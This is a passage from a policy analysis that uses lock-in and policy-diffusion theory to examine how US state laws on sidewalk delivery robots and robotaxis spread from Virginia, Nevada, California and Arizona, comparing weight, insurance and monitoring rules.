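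Numbers in a template may have a similar effect. Kahan and Klausner describe an experiment in which students estimated the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Students first asked whether the chance was above or below 1% gave an average estimate of 10.8%, those first asked about 90% gave 25.7%, and those asked neither question gave 19.1%. A committee that starts with another state's speed limit may likewise adjust it too little, though legislators, unlike the students, hear from lobbyists and engineers.

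*The value of uniformity.* A company that operates in 20 states would like to build one machine and write one set of instructions for it. Shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee this, because states can define robots identically and still set different weight limits. Most of the benefit goes to companies, so a legislature will probably consider it only if it wants to attract or keep them. Uniformity should matter more for trucks, which cross state lines, than for sidewalk robots, which seldom do.

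A flawed rule may stay in place because few people pay attention to it. A state with few robots will get few complaints about them, and its legislators may never reopen the law. Pierson points out that most people take part in politics only now and then and tend to filter out information that contradicts their beliefs. Staff shortages probably matter too, since the thinly staffed legislatures that copy the most text are also the least able to check later how it has worked. This is neglect more than lock-in, unless flaws are expensive to find.

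### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers to isolate the value of uniformity. Suppose an early template is worth 5 to each state that uses it, and an improved version is worth 8. Each other state with the same text adds 0.2 to that value, because matching rules make it easier for companies to operate there.

Suppose 20 states use the early template, which is worth 5 to each state, plus 0.2 for every other state that uses the same text. Each state then gets 5 + 0.2 × 19 = 8.8. A state that switches alone to a better text worth 8 gets only 8.0, because no other state shares it. So no state switches, although each would get 8 + 0.2 × 19 = 11.8 if all 20 switched together.

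The result depends on the size of the improvement and the number of adopters:

| States using the early template | Value of the improved text | Staying | Switching alone | What a state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8.8 | 8.0 | Stays |
| 20 | 9 | 8.8 | 9.0 | Switches |
| 10 | 8 | 6.8 | 8.0 | Switches |

If the improvement is worth 8, keeping the flawed rule and switching are equally good at 16 adopters. With fewer adopters, any state gains by switching alone, so a flaw should be easier to fix when somebody notices it early than ten adopters later.

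Even with 20 adopters, two or three states could get the rest to switch if they were willing to lose a little for a while. The first state to switch would drop from 8.8 to 8.0. The second would get 8.2 by switching and 8.6 by staying, and the third would get 8.4 either way. From the fourth state onwards, switching is better immediately. The early switchers would also end up with 11.8.

The example also leaves out the effort of passing a bill. Even a state that shares its text with no other state will keep the early template if that effort outweighs the improvement, which is worth only 3 to it. An agreement among states would then help only if it also made the bill easier to pass.

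### The case against

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they distinguish three situations. An early choice may last without doing harm, like a habit of parting one's hair on the left. It may turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. Or it may be an avoidable mistake, made when a better and feasible alternative was known. They count only the third as a failure. They would also consider it sensible to keep a flawed rule if changing it would cost more than the improvement is worth.

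They also think that people will usually escape an avoidable mistake, because doing so is profitable. In Arthur's example, the owner of technology B could subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones. Users who can foresee that B will become popular may choose it from the start. The 20 states would also escape if they had this foresight, since a legislature that expected the others to follow would willingly go first.

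Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, also dispute the standard examples. August Dvorak supervised the Navy study that seemed to prove his patented keyboard better than QWERTY, and other studies found little or no advantage. Sony's Betamax video recorders had about two years' head start on VHS. But VHS tapes recorded for longer, and VHS machines were outselling Betamax within months of going on sale in the United States under the RCA brand in 1977.

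Liebowitz and Margolis's most relevant evidence is Kobayashi and Ribstein's *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity* (1995), which studied the laws each state wrote to let people form limited liability companies. It found that the laws became uniform where uniformity was useful, and that herd behaviour did not explain this. Liebowitz and Margolis add that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. So states can copy one another without all keeping the earliest version.

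Flaws in robot and hiring rules may be less likely to be corrected than flaws in company law. Business lawyers work with company statutes constantly, and a business that dislikes one state's law can often organise under another's. A pedestrian whom a robot knocks down can't choose another state's robot law, and a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves call the role of lock-in "murkier" in law than in markets, because nobody profits from selling a better statute. Pierson likewise argues that people who improve institutions of any kind aren't rewarded with patents or venture capital.

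Legislatures do have some substitutes for an entrepreneur. A national conference can draft a common text, and a government can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it changed to metric measurements. Pierson thinks this worked because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everybody to do it together. The same is true of the states in the example, but switching would be expensive in a state whose robot companies had to scrap their machines.

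Whether it makes sense to leave a rule alone also depends on whose interests count. Legislators bear the political burden of a new bill, while pedestrians or job applicants live with the flaw. A change could be well worth making for the state as a whole and still not seem worthwhile to the legislators who would have to vote for it.

### Lock-in or contentment?

A rule may also last because its supporters still prefer it. Kahan and Klausner concede that most standard contract terms seem to work reasonably well, and the same may be true of most robot laws. If a legislature leaves a law unchanged, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether it is satisfied with the law or stuck with it.

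If later adopters drop a clause that early states keep, the early states may be locked in by the difficulty of changing a law. If later adopters keep the clause too, they may still be unhappy with it but value having the same rule as other states. In the example, a twenty-first state would get 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9.0 from the early template and 8.0 from the improved one, so it would copy the flawed text. Comparing early and late adopters may therefore miss lock-in that comes from the value of uniformity.

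Another way to test why a disputed clause survives is to look at bills that reopen the law for some other reason. The legislature is then already doing most of the work of passing a bill, so a clause it leaves unchanged probably has defenders or satisfied users. Committee records may show which. If the sponsors say they would write the clause differently today but can't get agreement, that is evidence of lock-in. If nobody complains, people are probably either content or not paying attention, and a survey of those the rule affects might show which.

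A sudden shock can also reveal that people already wanted a rule changed. In *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, Gulati and a co-author studied the terms for changing what the borrower has to pay in government bonds sold between 1995 and early 2004. They found evidence that issuers sometimes used the standard term without preferring it, and that the standard shifted only after a shock to how people interpreted it. If many states quickly amend their robot laws after a court ruling or a well-publicised accident, they may have been waiting for someone else to move first. They may also have learned something new, so the case for lock-in is stronger if legislators were already complaining before the shock.

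People can come to like a rule because they already live under it. Kahan and Klausner describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service at high prices and others with less reliable service at prices 30% lower. The two groups had similar incomes and used similar amounts of power. Offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group chose the one they already had, and only about 6% chose the other group's. Similarly, a legislature that says it likes its nine-year-old robot law may be sincere, but it might have liked a different law just as much.

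### Too early to know, too late to change

Robots and robotaxis add a problem of timing. Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects while it is young and easy to control. By the time the effects are visible, the technology is too embedded in economic and social life to control easily. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A state that writes a robot law before any robots arrive has to guess at the harms. If it waits for evidence, it will be regulating companies that already have fleets, customers and lobbyists.

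Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily correct once they discovered a mistake, rather than relying on better forecasting. A legislature could follow this advice by letting an agency set the weight and speed limits, so that changing them doesn't take a new statute. It could allow only a small fleet at first, which would give fewer companies a stake in the original terms. It could also require operators to report collisions and complaints, because even a rule that is easy to revise will stay the same if nobody is monitoring its effects. A sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, would force lawmakers to review it.

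Flexibility also has drawbacks. Pierson notes that lawmakers sometimes deliberately make rules hard to change, because people invest more readily when they trust that the rules will last. A robot company may hesitate to build a factory around a weight limit that an agency could lower next year, and a state that passed its law to attract that company would have good reason to offer a more permanent rule. An agency that can easily tighten a limit can also easily loosen it, and the company is more likely than pedestrians to be involved when it does.

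## How did Virginia's 2017 delivery robot law spread?

In January 2017 Starship Technologies, a delivery-robot company started by two Skype founders in 2014, demonstrated a robot to legislators at the Virginia Capitol. Lawmakers had already joined with the company on two bills, according to Rankin's *Rolling robots could soon be making deliveries in Virginia* (2017). Starship's lobbyist, David Catania, said existing law left it unclear whether a robot counted as a motor vehicle, and the company wanted to remove any doubt that its robots were legal.

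Senator Bill DeSteph sponsored Senate Bill 1207, and Delegate Ron Villanueva, who chaired the House Transportation Committee, sponsored House Bill 2016. *Virginia Is First State To Pass Legislation Governing Delivery Robots* (Kern, 2017) reported that Villanueva's colleagues were curious and offered no resistance, and that Amazon and Grubhub sent letters of support. The American Civil Liberties Union of Virginia had not been following the bills. The governor approved SB 1207 on 24 February, and the law was to take effect on 1 July.

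The Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; operation on sidewalks and shared-use paths* (2017), the text of HB 2016, allowed robots that weighed less than 50 pounds without cargo and went no faster than 10 miles an hour. They could use sidewalks, shared-use paths and crosswalks, but go onto a road only to cross it. A human operator had to actively control or monitor each robot. The act excluded robots from the definition of a vehicle and gave them a pedestrian's rights and duties, except that they had to give way to human pedestrians. Cities and counties could ban them from designated sidewalks.

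The act did not require insurance, and it exempted the robots from the state's chapter on commercial carriers of goods, which contains an insurance requirement. It also included no requirement to report collisions, no fee for using the sidewalk, and no rule on how much room a robot must leave for a wheelchair.

### Four more states in seven months

On 28 February, four days after Virginia's governor signed, Catania was in Boise presenting a similar bill to an Idaho House committee, as KIVI reported in *Robot bill advances in Idaho Legislature* (2017). The bill passed easily, and Idaho became the second state with a delivery robot law. Wisconsin's Assembly voted 97 to 0 for its bill, according to LegiScan's *Personal delivery devices and providing a penalty* (2017). The law took effect on 23 June, eight days before Virginia's. Florida passed its law the same month, and Ohio's took effect in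 September.

Legislators in Idaho, Wisconsin and Florida voted for the first three copies of Virginia's law before it took effect, so they could not have relied on its results. Starship helped draft the rules in all four states, according to Quartz's *Four US states already legalized delivery robots*.

The laws' wording is further evidence of this. Virginia required a braking system that brings the robot to a controlled stop "when active or engaged", and the same redundant phrase appears in Idaho Statutes' *Personal delivery devices* (2017) and Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices*. Virginia, Idaho and Ohio also do not count as an operator anyone who only "arranges for and dispatches" a robot.

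Idaho changed the text by raising the weight limit to 80 pounds, replacing the local power to ban robots with a power to regulate their safe operation, and requiring that robots not "unreasonably interfere" with pedestrians or traffic. Florida's law follows Idaho's almost word for word on the last two points. Either Florida worked from Idaho's act, or both worked from a revised Starship draft that Virginia never saw. The New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* repeats Florida's sentence on pedestrians and, like Florida's law, uses the term "mobile carrier".

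The table compares the first five states' laws in 2017 and after later amendments. The Ohio rows come from the Ohio Revised Code's *Operation of personal delivery device on sidewalks and crosswalks*, and the Wisconsin row comes from the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2017), an official summary of the act.

| Law | Weight without cargo | Top speed | Where the robot may go | Liability insurance | Human monitoring |
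|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | Under 50 lb | 10 mph | Sidewalks, shared-use paths, crosswalks | None | Active control or monitoring |
| Virginia, since 2020 | Up to 500 lb | 10 mph on sidewalks | Sidewalks and crosswalks; where there is none, the side of roads with limits up to 25 mph | $100,000 for all of an operator's robots | Not required |
| Idaho, 2017 | Under 80 lb | 10 mph | Sidewalks, crosswalks | None | Active control or monitoring |
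| Idaho, since 2022 | Under 550 lb | 10 mph on sidewalks | Sidewalks, crosswalks, sides of highways | None | Control or monitoring |
| Wisconsin, 2017 | Under 80 lb | 10 mph | Sidewalks, crosswalks | None listed | Control or monitoring |
| Florida, 2017 | Under 80 lb | 10 mph | Sidewalks, crosswalks | $100,000 for all of an operator's robots | Active control or monitoring |
| Florida, since 2021 | Set by the transportation department | 10 mph | Sidewalks, crosswalks | As in 2017 | As in 2017 |
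| Ohio, 2017 | Under 90 lb | 10 mph | Sidewalks, crosswalks | $100,000 | Active control or monitoring |
| Ohio, since June 2021 | Under 550 lb | 10 mph | Sidewalks, crosswalks | $100,000 | Active control or monitoring |

Some states made the law stricter when they adopted it. Florida and Ohio added an insurance requirement, and Ohio also made the company responsible when a technical malfunction causes its robot to break the rules.

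The 2017 weight limits suited Starship, whose robot weighed about 45 pounds. A rival, Marble, was testing a robot in San Francisco that weighed more than 80 pounds and would have been illegal in all four states where Starship helped draft the laws. Starship denied trying to keep competitors out.

The number of states with robot laws kept growing. *Are Robots Coming to a Sidewalk Near You?* (rkaufman, 2021) counted 21 in September 2021, out of 27 where legislators had introduced a bill. The trade publication Supply Chain Dive found at least 23 at the end of 2022. The Omniview (2026) gives at least 25 for 2024, but it is a blog, so that figure is the least reliable of the three. Growth has slowed, and much of the recent activity has been amending existing laws. In 2026, for example, Georgia's legislature passed a bill to raise its speed limit for robots from four to seven miles an hour, according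 to *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (Clemens, 2026).

### Heavier robots

Carl Hansen, who handles government relations for the robot company Coco, told Supply Chain Dive that differences between state laws often depend on which company led the push. Starship's bills of 2017 and 2018 suited a robot that carries about 20 pounds. In 2019 and 2020, Amazon and FedEx promoted bills for their own larger machines, including FedEx's Roxo, which could carry 100 pounds. In *Amazon and FedEx Push to Put Delivery Robots on Your Sidewalk* (2020), a WIRED article republished by the Teamsters, a FedEx spokesperson said the company was seeking authority to run Roxo "across the country". Law professor Bryant Walker Smith thought companies with good lobbyists had seen a chance to shape the rules "before everyone starts talking about it".

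According to the state transportation department's guidance, *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots that weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo, eleven times the weight Virginia had allowed three years earlier. They may travel at up to 12 miles an hour on sidewalks and 25 on roads and shoulders. Unlike the 2017 laws, Pennsylvania's requires companies to get the department's authorisation and limits robots to 32 inches wide.

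Pennsylvania's bill passed mainly along party lines, with Republicans in favour and Democrats calling it a job killer, and became law without the governor's signature (Pittsburgh City Paper, *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*). Elsewhere the parties were hardly divided. Louisiana's 2021 law, sponsored by a Republican and signed by a Democratic governor, passed 101 to 0 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate (Insurance Journal, 2021).

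Virginia rewrote its own law in the same year as Pennsylvania. The Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; changes related to devices* (2020) raised the weight limit from 50 pounds to 500, let robots travel along the side of slow roads where there is no usable sidewalk, and removed the duty to monitor them. It also filled the insurance gap by requiring at least $100,000 of coverage for damages from the "combined operations" of an operator's robots. That wording came from Florida's 2017 law, which had itself copied Virginia's original. Missouri later adopted the wording in a law that closely resembles Virginia's second version.

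Other early adopters also raised their weight limits. Idaho raised its limit from 80 pounds to 200 in 2020, and the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 528* (2022) raised it to 550. Ohio went from 90 pounds to 200 in April 2021 and to 550 eleven weeks later. Florida let its transportation department set the limit, which makes it the kind of easily revised limit that Collingridge favoured.

FedEx has since cancelled Roxo, but the limits that allowed machines of its size remain in the statutes, so other companies can still deploy robots that large.

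Kansas rejected delivery robot bills twice. Amazon helped draft the first, a 2020 bill for robots of up to 150 pounds, which failed after opponents raised concerns about lost delivery jobs. In 2022 Governor Laura Kelly vetoed another because it left minimum liability and responsibility for enforcement unclear, and legislators did not try to override her. Her veto is the clearest case of a government rejecting the template because of what it left out.

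### What cities did instead

San Francisco already had delivery robots on its sidewalks in 2017. That May, after Virginia's law was signed but before it took effect, city supervisor Norman Yee proposed banning them because he feared they would obstruct elderly people, children and people with disabilities, as Darrow (2017) reported in *High-Tech Haven San Francisco May Kick Delivery Robots to the Curb*. The city ended up restricting them tightly. Legislators drafting robot bills that summer could have foreseen the problem of sidewalk access, since Yee's proposal was in the news.

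In September 2022, Chicago's council approved a trial of delivery robots under two-year permits, and officials promised to assess whether the robots inconvenienced other people on the sidewalk. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022) said a working group had found that the trial would keep the city "competitive" and that such programmes had "rolled out successfully" in Los Angeles, Washington and Pittsburgh. But in Pittsburgh's pilot in late 2021, the company Kiwibot made four deliveries to customers and 972 simulated ones. Its robots struggled with cracked sidewalks and overgrown trees, and the company decided against a full service in the neighbourhood. Chicago seems to have noticed that other cities had tried robots, but not to have looked closely at the results.

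Delivery robots arrived in Chicago in 2024. In March 2026, two of them, one from Coco and one from Serve Robotics, smashed the glass of bus shelters within a week of each other. The city's pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. That deadline works like a sunset clause and forces a review that no state in the table has scheduled. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by revealing what needs improvement. Alderman Daniel La Spata said his constituents overwhelmingly opposed expanding the robots' use in his ward.

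Glendale, next to Los Angeles, had no rules for delivery robots when Serve began operating there in January 2025. By spring 2026, some council members still didn't know how many robots there were or who ran them. The council voted 3 to 2 for a moratorium while it writes rules, Restaurant Business reported in *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*. Mayor Ara Najarian, who voted against it, called it a "knee-jerk reaction" and said restaurants liked the robots. Serve said it was disappointed but understood the need for clear rules, and moved its robots to nearby areas.

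Boston wrote its conditions before inviting companies in. The city's *Sidewalk delivery robots* calls for no more than 12 robots at first, a speed of about five miles an hour and a weight of up to 150 pounds including cargo. Companies must hold insurance and be able to remove their robots when the city tells them to. Officials consulted the city's disability commission and a pedestrian group, and ran workshops in public libraries where children suggested how robots should behave.

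These four cities didn't copy one another closely, and none adopted the Starship template. But all of them required permission for robots to use the sidewalk, whereas the states allowed them there by right. Two smaller cities, Knoxville in Tennessee and Jackson in Wyoming, banned them outright. States can limit some city rules, and Virginia's 2020 law already bars its cities from licensing robots or charging for them.

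### Blocked ramps

In 2019 a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair complained that a Starship robot had trapped her in the street by stopping at a curb cut, the sloped section of curb that is a wheelchair user's only way onto the sidewalk. Starship paused its campus trial and later resumed it.

A robot waiting at a crossing can therefore do harm without touching anyone. A speed limit doesn't prevent this, and a duty to yield does so only if the robot detects that someone needs the spot where it is standing. Breakdowns cause the same problem, as when a Glendale council member described a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp. In 2020, a year after the Pittsburgh complaint, Pennsylvania's legislature passed its law allowing 550-pound robots despite opposition from accessibility advocates. Eric Boerer of Bike Pittsburgh pointed out that people walk at three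 or four miles an hour, a third of the speed the law allows on a sidewalk.

The national association of city transport officials took a similar view, saying that delivery robots "should be severely restricted if not banned outright", according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021).

The companies reply that accidents are rare. Coco called its bus-shelter crash the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries and said its robots go only about five miles an hour. In Chicago, Coco and Serve together reported a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles in 2025. These figures, which the companies compile themselves, suggest that serious collisions are uncommon. They are of little use for judging access, because they may not count a wheelchair user who has to turn back from a blocked ramp.

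Even a simple injury can be hard to count. A 33-year-old Chicagoan said he tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he walked away with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim on his behalf.

### DoorDash's model law

The newest target is New Mexico, where officials from DoorDash, the food delivery company, presented their robot, Dot, to state lawmakers on 14 July 2026 and gave them a model law, according to Montaño (2026), in *DoorDash is laying the groundwork to bring autonomous deliveries to NM*. Dot travels in bike lanes, which the 2017 laws did not address. A Kentucky bill introduced in February 2026 defines delivery robots to include machines that use bike lanes and road shoulders.

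DoorDash suggested that operators carry $100,000 of insurance for each robot. On this point its draft, the newest from a company, is plainly better than the first statute, Virginia's 2017 law, which required no insurance. It is also better than the rule in Florida's law and Virginia's second one, which requires $100,000 for all of an operator's robots together. A company with 50 robots would need $100,000 of cover under that rule and $5 million under DoorDash's. The difference matters most if several robots cause damage in the same year. If one robot badly injures one person, the cover is probably $100,000 either way.

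The $100,000 insurance requirement has not changed since Florida and Ohio chose it in 2017, even though robots have become several times heavier. Legislators in Virginia and Missouri adopted the same figure. This looks like the anchoring that Kahan and Klausner describe, although $100,000 may just be an amount of coverage that insurers sell readily and companies don't mind paying for.

### What moved the law

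Companies were mainly responsible for spreading the law. Starship's lobbyist took its bill from one state capital to another, and weight limits rose when larger companies wanted heavier robots. This is closer to states getting their bills from the same source than to one state influencing the next.

Some real diffusion happened too. Virginia took its insurance clause from wording that other states already had. *Tiny robots legislation rolls to governor's desk*, in The Missouri Times, reported that Missouri's sponsor had seen articles about what other states were doing. That could be learning or emulation, and he mentioned no results. There are also traces of competition. DeSteph wanted Virginia to be "open to growing this market", and Chicago wanted to keep up with other large cities. Nobody coerced the states, since federal vehicle safety law does not cover machines that use the sidewalk.

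There is little evidence of learning from results. No amendment that raised a weight limit came with a published safety record for the lighter robots, and no state in the table required operators to produce one. The best evidence of learning comes from refusals, such as the Kansas veto, and from cities that reacted to robots already on their streets.

The gaps in Virginia's first law fared differently:

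- **Sidewalk access** improved a little on paper. Idaho, Florida and Ohio told robots not to interfere unreasonably with pedestrians, and Virginia's 2020 law forbids them to block a public right-of-way. No state in the table sets a minimum space to leave for a wheelchair or a deadline for removing a stranded robot. In Virginia, failing to yield to a pedestrian costs at most $50.
- **Incident reporting** is still missing from all five states' laws. Michael Clamann, a safety researcher at the University of North Carolina, was already worried in 2021 about how crashes would be reported. Chicago's records exist because a city ran a pilot.
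- **Fees** went backwards in Virginia. The 2017 law was silent, and the 2020 law forbids cities and counties to tax or charge for robots.

These gaps lasted even though legislatures had chances to close them, so lock-in does not explain them. Four of the five pioneering states reopened their laws within five years, and Idaho and Ohio did so twice, so a sentence on collision reports would have been easy to add. Idaho amended its law in 2020 and 2022 without adding an insurance requirement, though a robot there may now weigh almost 550 pounds. Legislators mostly fixed rules that stopped companies from using their machines. No lobbyist represented pedestrians in Boise, and the people most likely to complain about a blocked ramp were complaining to city councils, which in Virginia had just lost much of their power to respond.

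## How did robotaxi laws spread from Nevada to half the states?

In April 2011, a lobbyist for Google asked a Nevada Assembly committee to imagine a driverless car that would come when called, take a passenger to work and then leave to collect someone else. The lobbyist, David Goldwater, also represented two cab companies at the hearing, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011). Google wanted the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write regulations for such cars and create a driver's licence endorsement for them. Goldwater asked for no money or tax breaks. He said that putting the law in place before the technology arrived could bring engineering and manufacturing to Nevada.

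Assemblyman Randy Kirner asked whether the work would happen in Nevada or might go to California, Arizona, Utah or Michigan. Goldwater replied that it was hard to commit to a place, but that companies would locate wherever the environment was good for them. No other state had such a law yet, but the company that stood to gain was already making the case to Nevada's legislators that they should compete for the work.

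The law that followed, Assembly Bill 511, left nearly all the detail to the DMV, but it defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive itself without a person's active intervention. While the bill was pending, Stanford CIS (2011), a law school research centre, called the bill's definition "unclear, even circular" and asked whether the state meant to test and certify a Lexus that could park itself. The enacted wording still didn't specify how much of the driving the car had to do.

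Nevada's DMV then built a fairly demanding permit system. By 2015, the Las Vegas Sun reported, a company could apply only after its vehicles had driven 10,000 miles. It also had to take state officials on a road test and renew the permit every year, and the DMV could bar it from driving on highways or in fog.

### California's permits

Goldwater told the Sun that Google had come to Nevada after regulatory trouble in California. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith thought the Nevada law was partly a stepping stone back to Google's home state. Google also helped pass a similar law in Florida in 2012, according to the International Business Times. That September, Governor Jerry Brown signed California's law, Senate Bill 1298, at Google's headquarters. Chea (2012) reported in *California governor signs driverless cars bill* that Google had lobbied for the law and that its cars had already driven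 more than 300,000 miles in the state.

The law therefore did not make testing possible. The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) opens with a finding that the state did not prohibit or specifically regulate autonomous vehicles, and that companies had tested them safely. It then sets conditions in stages:

1. To test a car, the manufacturer needs $5 million of insurance or equivalent security, and a licensed driver in the driver's seat who can take over at once.
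2. To go beyond testing, it applies to the DMV. It must certify that it has tested the technology on public roads, and that the car stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must survive for three years.
3. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that the cars are safe. If nobody will be in the driver's seat, it can add conditions or insist on a driver. It must notify the Legislature, and approval cannot take effect until 180 days after the application.

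California's law also avoids covering the self-parking Lexus. Its definition covers technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator" and expressly leaves out features such as parking assistance and adaptive cruise control. This is an early case of a later state correcting a flaw in Nevada's law.

California's Legislature gave the DMV until January 2015 to write the rules. The DMV issued testing rules in 2014, and Autoblog (2014) reported that a one-year permit for ten vehicles and 20 drivers would cost $150. The rules for cars with no driver took until February 2018, when the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) explained the changes.

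### Arizona and Uber's cars

Arizona started with a governor's order instead of a statute. Doug Ducey's 2015 order told state agencies to support testing, created an oversight committee and required a licensed person, authorised by the company, to monitor and operate each car, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*.

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving cars without a California permit. It argued that its cars fell outside the state's definition of autonomous vehicles because they still needed constant human monitoring. The DMV disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations. Within days Uber moved them to Arizona, where Governor Ducey publicly welcomed them. The permit would have cost very little, so Uber presumably objected to the legal status and reporting requirements that came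 with it.

The evidence only partly supports reading this as competition between states. Ducey's order was already more than a year old when Uber came, so he did not loosen Arizona's rules to win the company. The difference between Arizona's and California's rules did matter to Uber, but test cars can be moved by truck, and moving a factory or a taxi service with customers would be much harder. California kept its permit requirement, and Uber obtained permits there in March 2017.

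Competition may have influenced what both states did next. In 2017 California's legislature passed three bills that eased applications and extended testing, according to *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017), a paper for Nevada's legislature. Companies based in California had reasons to ask for those changes even without competition from other states. Ducey explicitly cited competition when he replaced his order on 1 March 2018, saying Arizona had to adapt "to remain competitive". The Cyber Hacker (2018), a blog, reproduced his statement along with a count of more than 600 self-driving cars on the state's roads.

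The new order both tightened and loosened the rules. It replaced a very short list of conditions with a longer one, and Phoenix New Times' *Arizona Issues New Rules On Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2018) described it as the end of an era of "unfettered" companies. It also set out how a company could run cars with nobody inside, which required the company to state in writing that its cars met the order's conditions, such as obeying traffic law and coming to a safe stop if the system failed. The state could suspend a company's permission if it broke the rules.

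Arizona had already issued its second order when one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, near Phoenix, on 18 March 2018. Phoenix New Times had reported on the order on 6 March, so it was not a response to the death, and MultiState's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a guide from a government relations firm, is wrong to place it after the crash. After the crash Ducey suspended Uber's testing but left his order in place. In 2021 Arizona's legislature considered a bill to write a framework for autonomous vehicles into statute, and the Arizona State Senate's *autonomous vehicles* summary of the bill listed the 2018 order's conditions as existing law.

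By then, legislators elsewhere had two working models to copy:

| | California | Arizona, from March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What a company files before running cars with nobody inside | An application with certifications and evidence of testing | A written statement that the cars meet the order's conditions |
| Who judges whether the cars are safe | The DMV, before launch | The company, although the state can suspend it later |
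| Earlier stage with a human driver | Required | Not required |
| Insurance | $5 million | The same as for an ordinary car |
| Routine reporting | Crashes, and occasions when a test driver took over | Much less |

An ordinary car in Arizona must carry insurance of at least $25,000 for one injured person, $50,000 for everyone injured in an accident and $15,000 for property damage, according to Tenley Smith's report for Connecticut's legislature, *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026). A company as rich as Google's parent could pay a much larger judgment from its own funds, so the low minimum matters most when a small start-up causes the crash.

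### The rush of 2017

In March 2017, Gibson (2017) reviewed autonomous vehicle laws for Kentucky's transportation cabinet in *Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Policies* and found that only eight states had passed them. In June, the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, counted 14 in *Adopting and Adapting State Policies for Automated Vehicles* (2017). By November, Stinnesbeck counted 21, plus the District of Columbia and five states whose governors had issued orders. The counts aren't strictly comparable, and Stinnesbeck's includes states that had only commissioned studies. Even so, such laws clearly became common in 2017.

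Texas and Georgia also adopted versions of the lighter model that year. Neither requires a human driver in a car at Level 4 or 5 of driving automation. Texas requires ordinary car insurance and bars its cities from writing their own rules. Georgia requires the higher minimum coverage it sets for commercial limousines, which starts at $100,000 for one injured person. Companies were testing in Texas before it had a law, and in 2015 the Sun had described Texas and Arizona as preferring existing law and outreach to new statutes.

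Nevada rewrote its pioneering autonomous vehicle law in 2017 to attract more companies. The first version had lasted less than six years, and no robotaxi service had opened yet. The new version allowed fully autonomous cars that could bring themselves to a safe state after a failure. It required companies that were testing to report certain crashes, and it stopped local governments from charging fees. As with delivery robots, companies wanted the change. General Motors, the carmakers' alliance and a coalition that included Waymo, Uber and Lyft all testified for it, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Industry embraces Nevada autonomous vehicle law*.

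The "SAVe" bills, which some companies could have used, did not catch on. *Georgia and Virginia legislation for automated driving and delivery robots* (Bryant Walker Smith, 2017) describes how these bills made a vehicle's manufacturer its legal driver and reserved this framework for manufacturers running fleets. Michigan passed one but softened it with a companion bill. A Georgia version did not become law, and Smith warned that a Maryland version would clearly shut out other developers. Many companies that write driving software do not build cars, so they had good reason to resist.

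In April 2026, 26 states allowed full deployment, according to MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands*. A July table from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), lists 25 states that allow it generally, plus Louisiana for commercial vehicles and Michigan for on-demand networks. The totals probably differ only because the two sources treat these special cases differently. States are still revising their laws. Texas, for example, has new safety rules, according to ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

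Insurance requirements are easy to compare and show roughly which model each state followed. Of the 25 states in the IIHS table, about half require only the insurance an ordinary car needs, and three (California, Nevada and New Mexico) require $5 million for deployment. The $5 million figure is more common among states that allow only testing. Five of those eight states use it, and so does the District of Columbia. California's figure, which may have come from an earlier draft, therefore spread mainly to places that have not opened their roads to robotaxis, while most states that have opened them chose terms closer to Arizona's.

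Some states combined the two models. MultiState describes a large middle group of states that borrowed California's permit requirement but supervise companies less or let them certify their own cars. Kansas requires a licensed driver on board for the first 12 months, with exceptions such as cars that have no manual controls. Arkansas requires one for the first six months. Both requirements add a limited form of California's staged approval to an otherwise permissive law.

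### A shared vocabulary

Uber's dispute with California was over a definition, and other states had definitions with similar problems. The levels of driving automation offered a solution. They come from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an engineers' association, and they sort systems by what the human has to do. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the person can stop supervising but must take over when the car signals them to. Levels 4 and 5 do not need a person to do either, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere in any conditions.

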